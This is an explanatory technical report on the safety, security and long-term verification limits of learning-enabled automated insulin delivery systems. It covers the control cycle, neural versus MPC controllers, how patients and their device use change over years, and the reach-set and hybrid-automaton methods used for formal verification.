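# Limits of safety, sustainability and security analysis for AI in closed-loop medical control over years of use

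## What are these systems, and what must hold over years of use?

In closed-loop medical control, a device measures the patient, computes a dose or stimulus, delivers it and then measures again. One such device treats type 1 diabetes, in which the body no longer makes enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin for the rest of their lives. Too little insulin leaves glucose high (hyperglycaemia, above 180 mg/dL), which damages eyes, kidneys and blood vessels over years, while too much drives it low (hypoglycaemia, below 70 mg/dL), and a severe low can kill within hours. An automated insulin delivery (AID) system, or artificial pancreas, does part of the dosing with a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and an insulin pump working in a loop.

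Automated insulin delivery (AID) performs well on the measures that trials use, mainly time in range, which is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants, in which AID raised time in range by 11.74%. It also cites an analysis of 28 trials that found similar rates of severe hypoglycaemia across the commercial systems and other insulin therapies. AID has helped millions of people, according to the University of Virginia's *AI, Full Automation Could Expand Artificial Pancreases to More Diabetes Patients* (2025).

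Many of the trials last days or weeks, though, and the real-world cohorts in that review run to about a year. A wearer may depend on the device for decades. The patient's body and habits, the hardware and the software all change in that time, and it is not obvious how much of what engineers showed before release still applies.

### One five-minute cycle

A cycle starts with the sensor, a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) worn on the skin. It estimates glucose from the fluid between cells just under the skin, typically every five minutes. Glucose in this fluid lags behind blood glucose, so each reading is slightly out of date. The lag matters most when glucose is changing quickly, after a meal or during exercise.

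The algorithm then combines the new reading with recent ones and its record of past insulin to predict glucose, usually about half an hour ahead. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a loop that predicts 30 minutes ahead. Control-IQ+, the algorithm in Tandem Diabetes Care's pumps, also predicts 30 minutes ahead, according to the company's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*.

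The algorithm then chooses the dose. Suppose the sensor reads 150 mg/dL and glucose has risen by 5 mg/dL at each of the last few readings. A straight line through those readings reaches 180 in six cycles, so the algorithm raises the insulin rate or adds a small correction dose. If the line fell towards 70 instead, the algorithm would cut the rate or stop delivery. Real controllers use more than a straight line to predict glucose, but they also compare the prediction with a target and choose the insulin that should close the gap.

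The pump pushes that amount under the skin, and five minutes later the sensor measures again. MiniMed, which makes a competing system, also describes adjustments and correction doses every five minutes (MiniMed, 2026). That makes 288 cycles a day, about 105,000 a year and just over a million in ten years, nearly all of them without anyone looking.

### Why a wrong dose is hard to undo

Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that rapid-acting insulin under the skin starts to work after about 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. Part of its effect lasts for hours after that. A controller can give more insulin if a dose was too small, but it can't remove insulin already delivered. After too large a dose, it can only stop the pump while the earlier insulin keeps lowering glucose. The wearer then has to be awake, notice the problem and eat sugar.

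The prediction horizon makes this worse, because the algorithm looks 30 minutes ahead and insulin delivered now has most of its effect later than that. A controller that considered only the predicted glucose would keep adding insulin before earlier doses had reached their peak effect. Designers therefore have the algorithm continuously estimate "insulin on board", meaning insulin delivered but not yet used up, and limit further doses accordingly. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the underlying model, and insulin sensitivity (how far one unit lowers this person's glucose at this time) changes.

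Some experimental systems deliver the hormone glucagon in addition to insulin, which lets the controller raise glucose as well as lower it. In a one-year Dutch study that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe, users of such a system spent about 80% of the time in range, with very little hypoglycaemia. However, the device is more complex and needs a glucagon that stays stable in it. The commercial systems discussed here use insulin alone.

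The delay also explains why users still have to announce meals. Commercial systems are "hybrid" closed loops, in which the wearer enters a meal's estimated carbohydrate, the pump delivers a meal dose, and the algorithm adjusts the rest of the insulin. The meal dose is large. In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, a bench study that connected the open-source controller OpenAPS to a simulated patient, a meal with 75 grams of carbohydrate required roughly 6 units. Announcing the meal means insulin can start working before the food raises glucose. Otherwise, the algorithm has to wait until glucose rises, the rise reaches the tissue fluid, and enough readings come in to distinguish a meal from noise.

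Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) measured that delay in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*. Their neural network detected 83.3% of meals, taking 25.9 minutes on average, and 16.6% of its detections were false alarms. Because insulin also needs time to start working, its first effect comes some 36 to 41 minutes after the meal. The false alarms are arguably more worrying than the delay, because each one can put insulin into a person who has not eaten. In their randomised crossover trial, which 13 of 15 adults completed, the system cut time above range by 10.8% after unannounced meals compared with a conventional controller. Time below range did not differ significantly, which is encouraging, but a trial with 13 people cannot settle much.

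Closed-loop systems can work without meal announcements, though omitting them has drawbacks. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a trial with 35 adults in which fully automated control kept time in range above 70% over the whole day. Commercial products are also moving toward full automation. MiniMed's new pump can add insulin when the wearer forgets or underestimates a meal dose, though the company still lists its fully closed-loop technology as investigational. The University of Virginia's *UVA Center for Diabetes Technology Deploys First AI-Driven Artificial Pancreas* (2024) says that systems such as Control-IQ, which grew out of the university's research, still rely heavily on users entering meals and exercise.

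The wearer is therefore an active and rather variable part of the loop. Even a careful carbohydrate count is incomplete, because fat and protein can delay and prolong the rise in glucose after a meal.

### How much of the control is learned

A learning-enabled system is a control system with at least one component whose behaviour comes from a fit to data. Even the simplest glucose predictor counts as such a component, because it is a regression, an equation whose few coefficients are fitted to past readings. For anyone who has to check the system, a regression differs from a neural network in size, since an engineer can read off what three or four coefficients do but not what thousands of weights do.

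Two older families of controller dominate the established work. A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller computes the dose from the present gap between glucose and target, the accumulated past gap, and the speed at which the gap is changing. It is simple and predictable, but it reacts only once glucose has moved. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast the effects of possible insulin sequences, delivers the first step of the best one, and repeats the process at the next reading. In a randomised crossover study that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite, MPC kept people in range 74.4% of the time and PID 63.7%. After an unannounced 65-gram meal, glucose was 181 mg/dL with MPC, just above the upper limit, and 220 mg/dL with PID. The weakness of MPC is that its forecasts, and therefore its doses, go wrong when the model no longer fits the patient.

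Neural-network and reinforcement-learning controllers (the latter adjust their dosing policy based on the results of earlier doses) were still at the research stage in 2026. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched the literature up to July 2026 and found seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing of any kind, five of them in type 1 diabetes. The true number is probably higher, because the review does not include the meal-detection trial by Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues, which appears to meet its criteria. Still, the literature is small, and two of the five type 1 trials tested advice on meal doses rather than automated delivery. There is less evidence for reinforcement learning. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a 16-week study of 15 adults with no control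 group, in which the software supported dosing decisions around fatty meals and exercise.

Commercial systems may contain parts learned from data. MiniMed's announcement describes what its meal detection does but not how it works, so an outside analyst cannot assume that it uses a fixed rule.

Boris Kovatchev's group at the University of Virginia ran the most instructive trial of a neural controller. The trial's protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), compares a "Neural Net Artificial Pancreas" with the university's own MPC algorithm and lists both as investigational devices. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used each controller for one 20-hour hotel session, in random order. Rodrigues and colleagues report time in range of 86.08% with the network and 87.25% with MPC, with an adjusted difference of 0.63 percentage points. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial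 Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) rounds to 86% and 87%. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues give 86.1% and 87.5%, but the slightly higher MPC figure does not change the result.

The network's advantage was speed, which matters for a pump with a small processor. It computed a dose in 1.4 milliseconds, about one-sixth of the 8.3 milliseconds MPC needed, because MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step while the network only evaluates a formula.

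The near-tie in glucose control is less surprising given that the researchers trained the network to copy the MPC algorithm, using about 4.5 million simulated days of it at work, rather than to find a better controller. Given identical inputs, the two recommended insulin rates that differed by 0.031 units per hour on average. This is good evidence that the copy is close in ordinary conditions, but we can infer little about rare ones, because an average can hide a few large errors and 15 people in a hotel for 20 hours will not encounter many unusual situations. Rodrigues and colleagues add that the trial was too small to establish formally that the network is no worse than MPC.

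A later pilot shows some of the spread around the average. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a test in which six adults spent seven days on their usual care and seven on a controller named AIDANET. Its network takes up 11 kilobytes, down from about 3,500 in the previous version. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of what the original algorithm would have given, and that no deviation occurred while glucose was below 70 mg/dL. At one dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% would come to about three doses a day. These may well be harmless, but that depends on the worst of them, and a week with six people is not enough to show how bad those could be.

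Kovatchev also hopes future versions will learn from the wearer's data. That would be a different kind of device from the one in the hotel, because its behaviour could come to differ from what its makers had tested.

### Safety, security and sustainability

Other medical devices also close the loop, with different delays. A pacemaker senses the heart's electrical activity and delivers a pulse when a beat fails to come in time. Adaptive deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, adjusts the current through implanted electrodes according to recorded brain activity. Automated anaesthesia adjusts a drug infusion according to a measure of how deeply the patient is unconscious, with clinicians in the room. An electrical pulse ends as soon as the device stops, and an anaesthetist can step in at once. With AID, insulin keeps acting after the pump stops, and no clinician is on hand.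 However, a short interruption in insulin delivery is usually tolerable, whereas stopping a pacemaker endangers someone whose heart depends on it.

Engineers call all of these cyber-physical systems, in which computers and a physical process (here a human body) act on each other. *Ensuring safety, security, and sustainability of mission-critical cyber-physical systems* (Banerjee, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2012) defines three properties that such systems need. Safety means avoiding hazards. Security means ensuring that information keeps its integrity, authenticity and confidentiality. Sustainability means maintaining long-term operation with green sources of energy. These definitions had to cover smart electricity grids, data centres and drones as well as health care, and they are too broad to check against a particular insulin pump. Ngabonziza and colleagues, two of whom also worked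 on the 2012 paper, narrow each definition.

Safety here means the safety of the human in the system, typically expressed as a limit on some continuous quantity. A violation is then a threshold crossing, such as glucose falling below 70 mg/dL, although the paper allows that violations can also be random events. A computer can test for such a crossing, but if every crossing counts as a violation, every existing AID system fails. In the hotel trial, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.88% of the time with the network and 1.79% with MPC, or about 27 and 26 minutes over a full day, and doctors regard figures like these as good control. A usable safety property therefore has to specify how low glucose can fall and for how long, which is partly a medical choice.

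For security, Ngabonziza and colleagues concentrate on data manipulation, meaning attacks that make the system report a false state of the patient. An attacker might interfere with the radio link, disturb the sensor with electromagnetic waves, light or sound, or insert malicious software into an update. They also consider wearers who falsify their own data, which most security work leaves out. In an AID system, a false glucose reading leads to a wrong dose within one cycle, so a security breach can become a safety breach without further action by the attacker. This narrower version of security excludes confidentiality.

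The definition of sustainability no longer includes green energy. It first becomes the ability to keep the cost of the resources for continuous running within a limit set at design time, and then narrows to how long the system runs without recharging. This is easy to measure but fits the main case poorly, because glucose sensors expire for reasons other than power, as Ngabonziza and colleagues note. An AID system with a full battery and an expired sensor is not running in any way that helps the patient, so sustainability has to cover sensors, supplies and other resources as well as energy.

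The three requirements also conflict. Shielding and tamper-proof hardware make a device harder to attack, but they add cost, weight and energy use to something a person wears all day.

Although the paper is dated 2026, the latest dated work in its reference list is from 2018, and it describes the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona that year as recent. Its argument has aged better than its figures, and its statements about what devices can do need checking one by one. For example, it says that glucose sensors expire after a week, but MiniMed now offers one that lasts up to 15 days.

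### The argument about long-term use

Engineers have three main ways to gather evidence that such a system meets its requirements. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a stated property for every case in a defined set. For a control loop, this usually means computing the reach set, which is every state the system can reach from a set of starting states within a given time, and showing that none of those states is unsafe. Simulation runs the controller on virtual patients, one case at a time. It is far cheaper than a clinical trial and can include situations too dangerous to try on people, but it covers only the cases engineers run and the physiology they have modelled. Runtime monitoring is software that checks the working system against a property and raises an alarm or intervenes when something looks wrong. It works with the real patient, but it can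 act only after there is something to detect.

Ngabonziza and colleagues argue that long use exposes the gaps these methods leave. Exact verification of a realistic system is intractable, so engineers compute an approximate reach set, and the result stays uncertain for some starting conditions. Developers usually respond by making those conditions improbable, but over years of daily use they eventually occur. Such conditions are called corner cases, which are rare combinations of circumstances that testing did not cover or left undecided.

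If a dangerous combination of circumstances has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on any given day, a participant in a 16-week trial has about a 1% chance of encountering it. Over ten years, the same person's chance rises to about 31%, and among thousands of wearers, someone will probably encounter it within days. These figures assume that the daily chance stays fixed and that days are independent, but neither assumption holds when a patient changes.

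The paper's clearest example is exercise straight after a meal. The wearer announces the meal and takes the recommended dose, as instructed, then goes for a hard run. Insulin sensitivity rises sharply, and the correct dose becomes an overdose that nobody can withdraw, even though no component has failed. A plain PID controller would meet the same corner case, and most of the argument likewise doesn't depend on neural networks. Learned components add another difficulty because their behaviour in rare conditions is harder to work out from the design.

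The paper groups three different problems under uncertainty. First, a case may be undecided because the computed set is larger than the true one and overlaps the unsafe region when the real system might not. More computation or a better method can resolve this. Second, a case may be missing because nobody thought to include it, such as an unusual sequence of meals and exercise. Third, the model may be wrong about this patient, so that even a flawless proof applies to the wrong system. Long-term use makes the second and third problems worse, while the first depends mainly on mathematics.

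The paper reports that AID users spend significant time in hyperglycaemia after meals, and that this time grows in proportion to meal intake. It attributes this to kinds of use that the tests did not include. This evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, because slow insulin alone, a simpler explanation, would produce the same pattern. A larger meal raises glucose further before the dose takes effect.

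Their remedy is a personal model that the system updates from the wearer's own data. One part describes behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of probabilities for moving from one activity to the next, so that engineers can simulate the sequences this person is likely to produce. Another part re-estimates the equations for glucose and insulin as the body changes. Because the chain favours probable sequences and corner cases are improbable, the authors propose expert rules to steer the search towards rare but critical sequences. The idea is reasonable, but the measurements in the paper come from a different problem, compressing heart signals to save energy. For insulin dosing, the paper supports both its thesis and its remedy by argument alone.

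## How do patients and their use of the system change over the years?

A personal model of the wearer would have to follow changes that differ widely in speed and size. Exercise alters insulin need within the hour, a course of steroid tablets alters it for days, and puberty alters it for years. Clinicians usually measure these changes by how much insulin a person uses, but this is only a rough guide to insulin sensitivity because it also depends on food, body weight, the glucose level reached and any insulin the body still makes.

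### Hours and days

Insulin need varies a good deal even in an ordinary week. *Coming of age*, a review of the artificial pancreas, reports an average variation within one person of 30% overnight and 20% during waking hours. Need can range from one-third to three times the planned delivery, even without illness. Hourly need varies even more. In *The high hourly overnight variability of insulin requirements*, its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was above 63% in each of the 55 adults. Such figures usually come from what a controller delivered, so they probably include some swings that the controller caused by giving too much and then holding back.

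On this time scale, exercise strengthens the effect of insulin and stress hormones weaken it. According to the review, activity, meal composition and the menstrual cycle are among the possible causes of the variation, but nobody knows how much each contributes. Engineers who want to model the causes separately therefore have little evidence to work from.

Steroid drugs have a larger effect, and it lasts for days. *A Practical Guide for the Management of Steroid Induced Hyperglycaemia* cites a study of people with well-controlled type 1 diabetes who took 60 mg of prednisone a day. They needed 70% more insulin on average, with increases ranging from 30% to 100%, and their glucose was still raised the day after they stopped. The increase did not depend on how much insulin they had used before, so a wearer's dosing history would not have predicted it. Infections usually raise insulin need as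 well. In both cases the need later falls, and a controller that has adapted by giving more insulin has to reduce it in time.

*Menstrual Cycle, Glucose Control and Insulin Sensitivity in Type 1 Diabetes*, a systematic review, found the evidence on how the menstrual cycle affects glucose inconclusive. Nine studies point to higher glucose in the luteal phase (the part of the cycle after ovulation), though not all of those differences were statistically significant, and two studies found no change. The reviewers think that the cycle affects some women and not others, in which case an average would be of little use for setting up one woman's device. Albaladejo‐Carrasco, Furió‐Novejarque and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling ovarian hormone effects on glucose–insulin control in type 1 diabetes*, add that ovarian hormones seem to influence several processes besides insulin sensitivity, and they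 found few mathematical models that include them. Existing controllers already compensate for some of this variation. In a study cited in *Closed-loop therapy*, a closed-loop system gave more time in range and less time below it in every phase of the cycle than a pump and sensor that did not form a full loop.

### Years

The longest record comes from the British CLOuD trial, which enrolled children and adolescents within 21 days of diagnosis. *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements* (Royston, Ware and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 of them, aged 10 to 16, who used a closed-loop system for up to four years. Their mean daily insulin was 27.2 units in the first three months, 54.0 units a year later and 65.7 units at the end. Much of the early rise probably occurred because the patients lost the insulin production they still had at diagnosis. Growth and puberty presumably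 added to it, but the team did not record puberty and lacked weights for some periods, so the data can't separate the causes.

This drift is hard to see from day to day, even though need more than doubled over the four years. In the steepest year, average daily need rose by less than a tenth of a unit from one day to the next. Ordinary daily variation was much larger, at 22% to 24%, or about 6 units in the first months.

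Children's insulin doses rise faster than their body weight. *Glycemic control, including Time in Tight Range (TITR) evaluation, in children* (Tarasiewicz, Bartnikowska and colleagues, 2026) followed 50 Polish children for three years on the MiniMed 780G, a hybrid closed-loop system. The children had lived with diabetes for about four years on average when they started. Their daily insulin dose rose from 0.69 to 0.84 units per kilogram of body weight, an increase of 22%.

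Adults may change much less. In *Extended Use of the Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System in Adults*, Renard, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) followed 75 French adults for a year, and their daily insulin stayed at about 46 units. But a year is too short to show the effects of ageing or gradual weight gain.

Pregnancy brings larger changes within months. In *Insulin Requirements and Carbohydrate to Insulin Ratio*, a study of women on insulin pumps, the median daily dose of women of normal weight rose from 33 units at 13 to 14 weeks to 50 units at 33 to 35 weeks. The obese women's median rose from 54 to 63 units, but there were only ten of them and the change was not statistically significant. In *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*, one woman's daily dose rose from 31.2 to 54.4 units, with a slight dip in the first trimester.

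Insulin requirements can fall late in pregnancy after months of rising. *Falling Third Trimester Insulin Requirements and Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes* covers 350 people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. Requirements fell by at least 15% in the third trimester in 54 of them, including 36 of the 146 with type 1 diabetes (about a quarter). A model that extended the previous months' rise would have given these people too much insulin.

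### The minimal model

The minimal model is the standard way to express insulin sensitivity in equations. In *Origins and History of the Minimal Model of Glucose Regulation*, Bergman (2021) recounts how he and Claudio Cobelli built it in 1978 from tests in which his laboratory injected glucose into a vein and took blood every minute for three hours. They wanted the simplest equations that fitted the data and whose parameters could be estimated from one test on one person. No version worked until they added a delay to insulin's action. Later experiments traced the delay to the slow movement of insulin from the blood into the fluid between cells.

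The original model had no meals in it. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, give a version with a meal term:

dG/dt = −(p₁ + X) · G + p₁ · Gb + Ra / V

dX/dt = −p₂ · X + p₃ · (I − Ib)

G is the glucose concentration in the blood and Gb its baseline. I is the insulin concentration and Ib its baseline. X is the delayed action of insulin, the fraction of glucose per minute that insulin removes or keeps the liver from releasing. Ra is the rate at which glucose from a meal enters the blood, and V is the volume in which it spreads, both per kilogram of body weight. The coefficient p₁ describes how glucose returns to baseline without extra insulin, which Bergman calls glucose effectiveness. The coefficient p₃ sets how strongly extra insulin builds up insulin's action, and p₂ sets how quickly that action fades.

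Insulin sensitivity is the ratio S = p₃ / p₂. If insulin stays at a constant level above baseline, X rises until dX/dt is zero, where X = (p₃ / p₂) · (I − Ib). S is therefore the effect on glucose per unit of extra insulin. *An Analysis of Glucose Effectiveness* uses S explicitly, writing p₂ · S in place of p₃. Ngabonziza and colleagues also multiply the ratio by V, which changes its units but not its role.

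Similarly, for a single dose, the total of X over the time the dose acts equals S times the total extra insulin in the blood. This extra insulin is proportional to the dose, provided the body clears insulin at a constant rate. A 30% rise in sensitivity therefore raises total X as much as a 30% larger dose.

In a person without diabetes, the pancreas makes up for such changes. Bergman and his colleagues found that insulin sensitivity multiplied by the insulin response to injected glucose stays roughly constant, so someone whose sensitivity halves produces about twice the response. In type 1 diabetes, the controller and the wearer have to make this adjustment between them. The minimal model describes how a given S affects glucose, but it has no equation for how S changes over a day or a decade, so anyone who simulates years of use has to supply one.

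### Exercise after a meal

Ngabonziza and colleagues describe a corner case, a hard run straight after a meal, but give no numbers. Simple arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Suppose a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate raises glucose by 240 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 40 mg/dL. Six units then cancel the meal's effect, so a person who starts at 140 mg/dL ends at 140 mg/dL.

If the run raises insulin sensitivity by 30%, each unit lowers glucose by 52 mg/dL and the six units together lower it by 312 mg/dL. The person took the correct dose for the meal but ends at 140 + 240 − 312 = 68 mg/dL, just below the limit for hypoglycaemia.

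The outcome depends heavily on starting glucose and meal size. From 140 mg/dL, insulin sensitivity has to rise by more than 29% before glucose ends below 70, while from 110 a rise of 17% is enough. With a 90-gram meal, 9 units of insulin and a 30% rise in sensitivity, glucose starting at 140 would end at 32 mg/dL, which is a medical emergency. The error grows with the dose, so exercise is riskiest after the largest meals.

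This sketch adds up the total effects but leaves out their timing, although a fast-absorbed meal can raise glucose well before the insulin peaks, with the low coming hours later. It treats every unit of insulin as equally strong, whereas in the minimal model X multiplies G, so insulin lowers glucose by less when glucose is already low. It also leaves out the extra glucose that the liver can release during a low, which would make the low milder, and the glucose that working muscles take up without insulin, which would make it deeper.

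The most important omission is the controller, which can suspend insulin. The adults in the study by Renard and colleagues used about 46 units a day. If half of that is background insulin, stopping the pump for an hour withholds roughly one unit. At the raised sensitivity, that unit would lower glucose by 52 mg/dL, so without it the person would end at 120 mg/dL instead of 68. But insulin acts slowly, so a controller that suspends delivery only when it predicts a low within 30 minutes can't fully prevent that low.

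Some systems let the wearer prepare for this. Control-IQ has an exercise mode that targets 140 to 160 mg/dL and suspends background insulin when predicted glucose is below 80, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*. The wearer has to switch this mode on. The arithmetic also doesn't show how often such an overdose causes low glucose. Over the year that Renard and colleagues studied, the adults' glucose was below 70 for only 1.2% of the time on average, with whatever mix of meals and exercise they had.

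### Missed meals and invented ones

People also change how they use the device. Engineers call it an operational deviation when someone uses a system in a way that its design and tests did not assume. The usual example is a meal the wearer does not announce.

The CLOuD participants announced fewer meals and less carbohydrate to the system over four years. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* (Royston, Ware and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median number of meal doses fell from 5.5 to 3.7 a day. The carbohydrate they entered fell from 236 to 184 grams a day, at an age when most people eat more. Their settings changed to give 1.3 units of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate instead of 0.6, but glucose still rose further after meals than before. The controller made up part of the shortfall in meal insulin with more background insulin, which arrives later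 than a meal dose would have. Time in range fell from 81% to 65%.

The team had no food diaries and inferred missed meals from the data, so some participants may have just eaten fewer, larger meals. The data also don't show late announcements, because the app records when wearers enter a meal, not when they start eating. Each period had only 29 to 42 participants. The analysis counted only days when the system ran in closed-loop mode at least half the time, which leaves out days when a wearer had mostly stopped using automation.

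The pattern was different among the Polish children, whose carbohydrate entries rose from 193 to 221 grams a day over three years, but whose automatic correction doses also grew, from 11% to 16% of all insulin. Tarasiewicz and colleagues conclude that users relied more on the algorithm over time. They suggest that children entering puberty count carbohydrates less carefully, although they did not assess diet or record puberty.

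*Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses*, a study of children aged 6 to 12, found that missing a meal dose affected glucose less with a closed loop than with a pump and sensor alone. The researchers caution that older users, who manage more of their own treatment, may fare differently. Announcing a rough meal size also works fairly well. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a randomised trial of adolescents on the MiniMed 780G, in which those who chose one of three preset meal sizes had 73.5% time in range, against 80.3% for those who counted carbohydrates. An adolescent who would otherwise skip the announcement may well be better off with the presets.

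Some users do the opposite and announce food they have not eaten. In *Does minimed 780GTM insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?*, participants entered 221 grams of carbohydrate a day into the pump at three months but recorded 185 in their food diaries. At six months the figures were 230 and 184. People tend to leave food out of diaries, which could explain part of the gap, but invented entries are also plausible because they make the pump give more insulin. At one unit per 10 grams, the six-month gap of 46 grams would mean between 4 and 5 extra units a day.

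Doctors sometimes advise users to give the system false information. MiniMed's SmartGuard algorithm reduces a meal dose when it predicts low blood glucose, and users can't disable this function. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian expert statement, describes the resulting doses as too small in pregnancy and suggests entering 10% to 70% more carbohydrate than the woman plans to eat. It warns against relying on this method with Control-IQ. A safety feature designed for the general user thus leads some users to enter false data, and if the algorithm adapts to past meals, it adapts partly to those false entries.

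### Alarms, manual mode and giving up

Alarms only help if the wearer leaves them on. The best evidence on this is indirect because it comes from children who used glucose sensors without automated insulin delivery. In *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring*, 25 children stopped using their sensors over 24 months, seven of them because of too many alarms. This count excludes children who kept the sensor but silenced its alarms.

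Wearers can also leave automatic mode. The pump then delivers preset rates, and the controller's safety properties no longer apply. Among 71 Australian children and adolescents in *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, average time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months, and ten eventually stopped using it. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that up to a third of users of one first-generation system stopped using the algorithm within three to six months. Their reasons included supply problems, frustration with the technology, discomfort from wearing it and more work than they had expected. In one diverse group of adults, 31% of users never turned the closed loop on.

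Newer systems seem to retain more of their users. The French adults spent a median of 95.6% of the year in automatic mode, and only one left the study early, to move abroad. However, they had all completed an earlier trial, 74 of the 75 already wore a pump from the same maker, and one of the paper's main authors works for that maker. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* is a useful check because it covers routine care. Among the 87 users of the same system with data at both the start and 12 months, 98% of their time was in automatic mode at 12 months.

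Nearly all of these studies lack data on some patients. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* started with 558 users of an open-source system, and 77 stopped sending data within six months. Only 15 of them confirmed that they had stopped using it, so the share who quit is somewhere between 3% and 14%. Other researchers select their participants in advance. Fisker, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Performance of Two Systems for Automated Insulin Delivery in Adults*, studied 139 Danish adults who had used their systems for well over a year, but included only people whose sensor was active at least 85% of the time, so the averages describe people who managed to keep the system running.

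### Benefits that last

Even with that caveat, many users keep most of what they gain. The Polish children had 73% time in range before they started, 81% after six months and 78% after three years. Time below 54 mg/dL fell from 1.1% to 0.5%. Most of the lasting gain came from less time above 180 mg/dL, which was 22.5% before they started and 19.1% after three years. But time above 180 had been rising again since the first year, and by the end it was no longer statistically different from the starting level. The researchers had required more than 70% of time in automatic mode, so these results are better than a typical clinic would see. In January 2025, Bombaci, Passanisi and colleagues wrote in *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents* that there was still no strong evidence of sustained effectiveness beyond one year with this system in young people.

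A much larger study, which Tarasiewicz and colleagues cite, covered 100,000 people who used the same system in automatic mode. Their time in range was 75.5% in the first month and 73.3% over the next 12 months. The French adults' time in range rose from 44.6% to 62.3%, and their time below range did not increase. Some of the early improvement wore off among those who had used the system since the start of the original trial. Their HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over about three months, fell from 8.4% to 7.0% in 13 weeks and was 7.2% a year later.

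A decline in glucose control over time does not by itself show that the device stopped helping, because adolescence and the loss of the body's own insulin make diabetes harder to control with any treatment. In the CLOuD trial, time in range fell by 16 percentage points among closed-loop users, but Royston and colleagues note that they had better glucose control over the same 48 months than the comparison group on standard insulin therapy.

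## Over what time span can formal verification of the whole loop prove safety?

Formal verification looks well suited to patients who vary this much, because one proof can cover every meal, sensor error and starting glucose in a defined set, including combinations nobody thought to simulate. But engineers have to define those sets and, with most methods, choose the time span the proof covers. *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) is probably the most complete published attempt to verify an insulin loop, and it covers one night.

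### What a whole-loop proof has to specify

A proof of this kind needs equations for the patient, a controller, a set of starting states, a set of disturbances and a set of unsafe states. Write x for the patient's state (glucose, insulin in several parts of the body, food still in the gut), u for the insulin rate and d for the disturbances. The patient equations then have the form

dx/dt = f(x, u, d)

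The controller takes a reading every five minutes and holds u constant until the next one. The loop is safe up to time T if no run that begins in the starting set, with disturbances from the disturbance set, enters the unsafe set before T.

Chen and colleagues used the Dalla Man model of the patient, which is more detailed than the minimal model and has up to nine state variables in their version. Their controller switches between five preset insulin rates. It moves to a higher rate when the sensor reads 80, 120, 180 or 300 mg/dL and back down at 75, 115, 175 or 295. Glucose starts between 120 and 160 mg/dL, and the person eats a meal with 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate. Each sensor reading can be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction. Over the next 12 hours glucose must never fall below 70 or rise above 300, and in the last two hours it must stay between 70 and 180.

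No existing system can keep glucose between 70 and 180 whatever the wearer does, so Kushner, Bequette and colleagues attach a usage scenario to each safety property in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*. Each scenario limits the size and timing of meals, exercise, and what the user announces. The proof covers only people who stay within the scenario. The scenario that Chen and colleagues chose, for example, excludes someone who goes for a run after dinner or eats again at midnight.

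The time limit suits tasks that end better than treatment that lasts for life. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) sets up the same kind of problem for drone collision avoidance and includes a set of states in which the task is finished. An encounter ends when the other aircraft leaves sensor range, so a 20-second horizon covers all of it. Diabetes has no finished state, so any horizon shorter than a lifetime is the analyst's choice. Clavière and colleagues also assume that the networks stay unchanged after training, so their analysis doesn't cover a controller that keeps learning from its wearer.

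### Hybrid automata and undecidability

Glucose changes smoothly while the controller switches suddenly, so the standard mathematical description of the two together is a hybrid automaton. It has a finite set of modes, each with its own differential equations, as well as conditions for jumping between modes and rules for what a jump changes. The controller with five insulin rates has one mode for each rate. RWTH Aachen's *Glycemic control*, a smaller test problem for verification tools, expresses the minimal model as an automaton with four variables and two or three modes. RWTH Aachen's *Glycemic control polynomial version* has six or nine modes.

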